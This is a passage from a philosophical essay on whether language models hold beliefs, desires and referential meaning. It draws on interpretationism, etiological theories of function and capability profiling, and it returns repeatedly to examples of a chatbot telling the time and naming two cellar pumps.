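This is a convincing account of what Turing thought about learning. The claim that the game was only a thought experiment is less convincing, since Turing wrote of waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes that experiment to mean building a learning machine. On either reading, the persona in Jones and Bergen's games looks like the sort of coaching Turing distrusted. The Finnish procedure is closer to his idea, because the model learned how to play on its own.

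Turing also wrote, in 1948, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who has found out the rules of its behaviour may see no intelligence where another person does. Turing was right about what we attribute to things, but Dennett used the Martians to argue that whether something has beliefs doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

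### A pump called Bertha

*Interpretationism*, which includes Dennett's view, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, applies this view to language models. A library contains meaningful sentences without meaning anything by them, and a model's sentences might likewise get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Lederman and Mahowald think this comparison has a problem when a model uses a new name for a new thing.

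Suppose a woman describes two pumps in her cellar, one leaking and one noisy, and asks a chatbot to name them. It calls the leaking one Bertha and the noisy one Otto. Later it advises her to switch Bertha off before she mops the floor. Nobody in the training text used "Bertha" for that pump, so the name can't have got its reference from that text. We can easily explain the advice by supposing the chatbot meant the leaking pump and believed this pump would wet the floor again. An explanation in terms of the chatbot's weights would involve billions of multiplications.

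The woman may be the real source of the reference, since she asked for the names and adopted them. But that doesn't explain why the chatbot advised her to switch off the right pump. Lederman and Mahowald cautiously conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes the bolder claim that treating a language model as a rational agent is the best available way to explain what it does. One reader objected that we expect different things of a thermostat and a person when we say they "want" something, so we have to learn what to expect when we say it of a chatbot. Another pointed to "shocking gaps" in the models' understanding. That exchange dates from 2024, and newer models may have fewer gaps, but the chatbot without a clock shows why such gaps matter.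 When a person states the time to the minute, we can infer that she has looked at a clock, but we may miss a tram if we infer the same about a chatbot.

The woman in Lisbon gains little by attributing beliefs and desires to the chatbot rather than simply saying "it reads the clock and reports the result", and the same is true of the owner of a thermostat. Attributing them helps more if she asks the chatbot to plan an evening that ends in time for the last tram, because there are countless ways to do that and she can predict that the plan will be one of them.

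Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue, partly from research into the networks' inner workings, that language models meet key conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. Such research is useful because good predictions alone cannot rule out a machine like Block's, which looks up its replies in a table.

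### Whose belief is it?

Anyone who interprets a chatbot as having beliefs has to say what holds them. Suppose that at five past two, one user asks a chatbot to play a detective in 1926 whose pocket watch shows ten past four, while another asks it for the real time. The same network weights can serve both conversations at once. If the beliefs belong to the network, then it believes both that it is ten past four and that it is five past two.

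We could instead attribute the beliefs to each conversation, so that they begin when the user starts typing and end when the text is gone. But one conversation can contain more than one set of beliefs. The detective the chatbot is playing insists that it is ten past four, but when the user drops the story and asks for the real time, the chatbot gives it correctly. To predict both replies, we need to distinguish what the character believes from what the chatbot can report outside the story.

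Desires vary even more clearly with the instructions. GPT-4.5 behaved much more like a person when given a persona, though its weights were the same. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a *language agent*, a program that uses a language model to decide what a simulated character does. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The same model could run a character who hates parties, so if anything wants the party, it is the agent with that description.

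*AI Wellbeing* explains that for a *dispositionalist*, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on everything it is disposed to do. A dispositionalist has to decide whether to include what the network would do under other instructions. If we include it, the network will have few stable desires, though it will have many stable abilities. The belief that Lisbon is in Portugal will help explain the replies of the detective and of most other characters. So it makes sense to attribute general knowledge to the network, and most desires to a conversation or a character within it.

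In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) raise the same question about groups of machines. Testing single drones may reveal little about what a swarm can do. Similarly, a network and a clock can tell the time together, although the network can't do so alone.

### What training selects

The historical account requires something in a language model's past that could play the role of natural selection. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have considered whether training could play this role, as has Patrick Butlin.

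A model first learns to predict text. It assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next piece more probable. In later training, people judge the model's replies, and the algorithm makes the kinds they prefer more likely. This training is more like a rat learning to repeat a response that brought food than like natural selection, which needs a population.

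Suppose one of the model's internal states becomes active during passages about Lisbon, and training strengthened it because it helped to predict words such as "Portugal". The state then has an etiological function, and it fails if it becomes active during a passage about Porto. But it isn't obvious whether the state is about Lisbon or only about how people write about Lisbon. The frog raised a similar problem, since its state could be about the fly or only about the light from the fly. While the model learns to predict text, only the words affect how its weights are adjusted, so a false statement about Lisbon shapes them as readily as a true one.

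During later training, Lisbon's actual location can affect the weights if people check replies against a map before judging which they prefer. But if they rely on memory, training will favour whatever they find convincing. The case that a model's states are about the world would be strongest if training regularly corrected the model against the facts. Engineers could, for example, have the model request the time from a clock and then score its replies against the true time. If training kept a state because it made those replies match, we would have good reason to say that the state was about the time.

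Even then, a state in the finished network might be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, rather than something training selected. To find out, researchers could save copies of the network during training, disable the state in each copy and see whether the replies got worse.

### One set of weights, two histories

Suppose two companies train copies of the same network on the same ten thousand questions. Judges at one company prefer true replies, and judges at the other prefer replies that sound confident. The true reply to every question happens to sound more confident, so the companies, like the two CoinRun teams, can end up with identical weights.

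At nine in the evening, a user asks each network the time without giving it a clock, and both reply "It is 14:05". On the etiological account, the network trained for truth has failed, while the one trained for confidence has done what its training favoured. Yet anything that would improve one network's answer would also improve the other's.

It is less clear that their internal states would differ in content. On Neander's approach, a state may represent the same thing in both networks, because the same features of the text trigger it. On Millikan's approach, the state exists in each network because it contributed to a different kind of success, so its content might be "this is true" in one and "this will sound confident" in the other.

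An ordinary copy of a network raises no such difficulty, because it gets its functions from the original's training, much as an organism gets its functions through its genes. A file of random numbers that happened to match the network's weights would be another Swampman. It would answer questions about Lisbon just as well, but no training would have produced it.

A user who wants to know whether to trust either company's chatbot should test it on questions where the true answer differs from the confident one. The chatbot's training history helps her choose those questions. If she learns that the judges rewarded confidence, she has good reason to ask it the time without giving it a clock.

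### Meaning without a speaker

Some philosophers doubt that a language model's outputs have literal meanings, let alone express beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs could have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lay behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. On this view, a user may find a meaning in "It is 14:05", but that doesn't give the output a literal meaning.

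An opponent can accept that language models have no intentions and still reject the conclusion. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that their outputs can be meaningful and true or false, and its subtitle mentions *design intention* and *derivative reference*. It rejects Steffen Koch's proposal that a name in a model's output refers to whatever the writers of the training text used it to refer to. The speaking clock shows why the designers' intentions might be enough to make an output true or false. The clock intends nothing, but its announcement is wrong if the mechanism is ten minutes slow. A chatbot connected to a clock can be wrong in the same way, whether or not it believes anything.

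This reply attributes derived intentionality to a chatbot's words but doesn't explain the chatbot's wants. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, considers the reasons behind speech. People usually ask a question because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. We have reasons for what we say even though our speech comes from neural mechanisms, so the fact that a network calculates its replies doesn't settle whether it has reasons for them. We would have to find out what the replies depend on. For instance, someone who only wanted the woman in Lisbon to know the time would have no further reason to tell her once she mentioned that she could see a clock.

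### One ability at a time

Long conversations make language models seem more like speakers than ELIZA ever did. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ELIZA soon stops seeming like a speaker, while a language model does not. Freire and colleagues reply that a more consistent performance may only strengthen the illusion. They are right that an impression is not evidence of a mind, however long it lasts. But we shouldn't dismiss the performance too, because some abilities consist in getting things right in new situations. Freire and colleagues therefore recommend describing AI systems one capacity at a time.

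Meertens and colleagues offer a method for this. They set aside consciousness and ask how well a system can take in, store and use information for goal-directed action, which they call *awareness*. They want an assessment to suit the system's own domain, to work for a single machine or a group, and to predict how well the system will do its tasks. The result is a profile with several dimensions, not a single score. For the time of day, part of a chatbot's profile might look like this:

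| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| reporting the hour | ask at random times and compare the replies with a clock |
| converting between cities | give the time in Tokyo and ask for the time in Lisbon |
| keeping track of a delay | ask again after an unannounced pause |
| recognising ignorance | remove the clock and see whether the chatbot still states a time |

A chatbot without a clock could do well on the conversion and ignorance tests but badly on the other two. Asking only whether it "understands time" would miss this difference. The tests would also treat the two companies' networks alike.

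With this method, as with the measures of goal-directedness, people must choose what to test and what counts as success. A novelist who wants the detective to stay in 1926, for example, would not test the chatbot against a real clock. We also cannot learn from a profile whether the chatbot has subjective experience, a question Meertens and colleagues deliberately leave open.

### After the last user logs off

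Suppose nobody is left to read the replies, but a chatbot with a clock still opens the greenhouse windows at noon. It would keep its ability to act at the right hour. If it also wrote "It is noon" in a log, the sentence would have only derived meaning, like the text in WordStar. An interpretationist could say that the chatbot still wanted the windows open, but a simpler description would predict its behavior just as well, as with the thermostat in the empty house.

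Observers with different interests could agree on how often the chatbot's reports match the clock. They would disagree about whether "ten past four" is right, since it is right for the novelist but wrong for a reader with a tram to catch. They might also disagree about what the chatbot wants, if one means the detective in the story and the other means whatever stays the same when the story ends.

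An exact duplicate of the chatbot with a different history would give the same answers to the same text and would need the same clock. If the duplicate had arisen by chance, nobody would have designed it to tell the time, and no training would have favoured its states because they matched the hour. But if it controlled the greenhouse windows and its clock was an hour slow, the windows would open an hour late and the tomatoes would get as hot as they would with the original.
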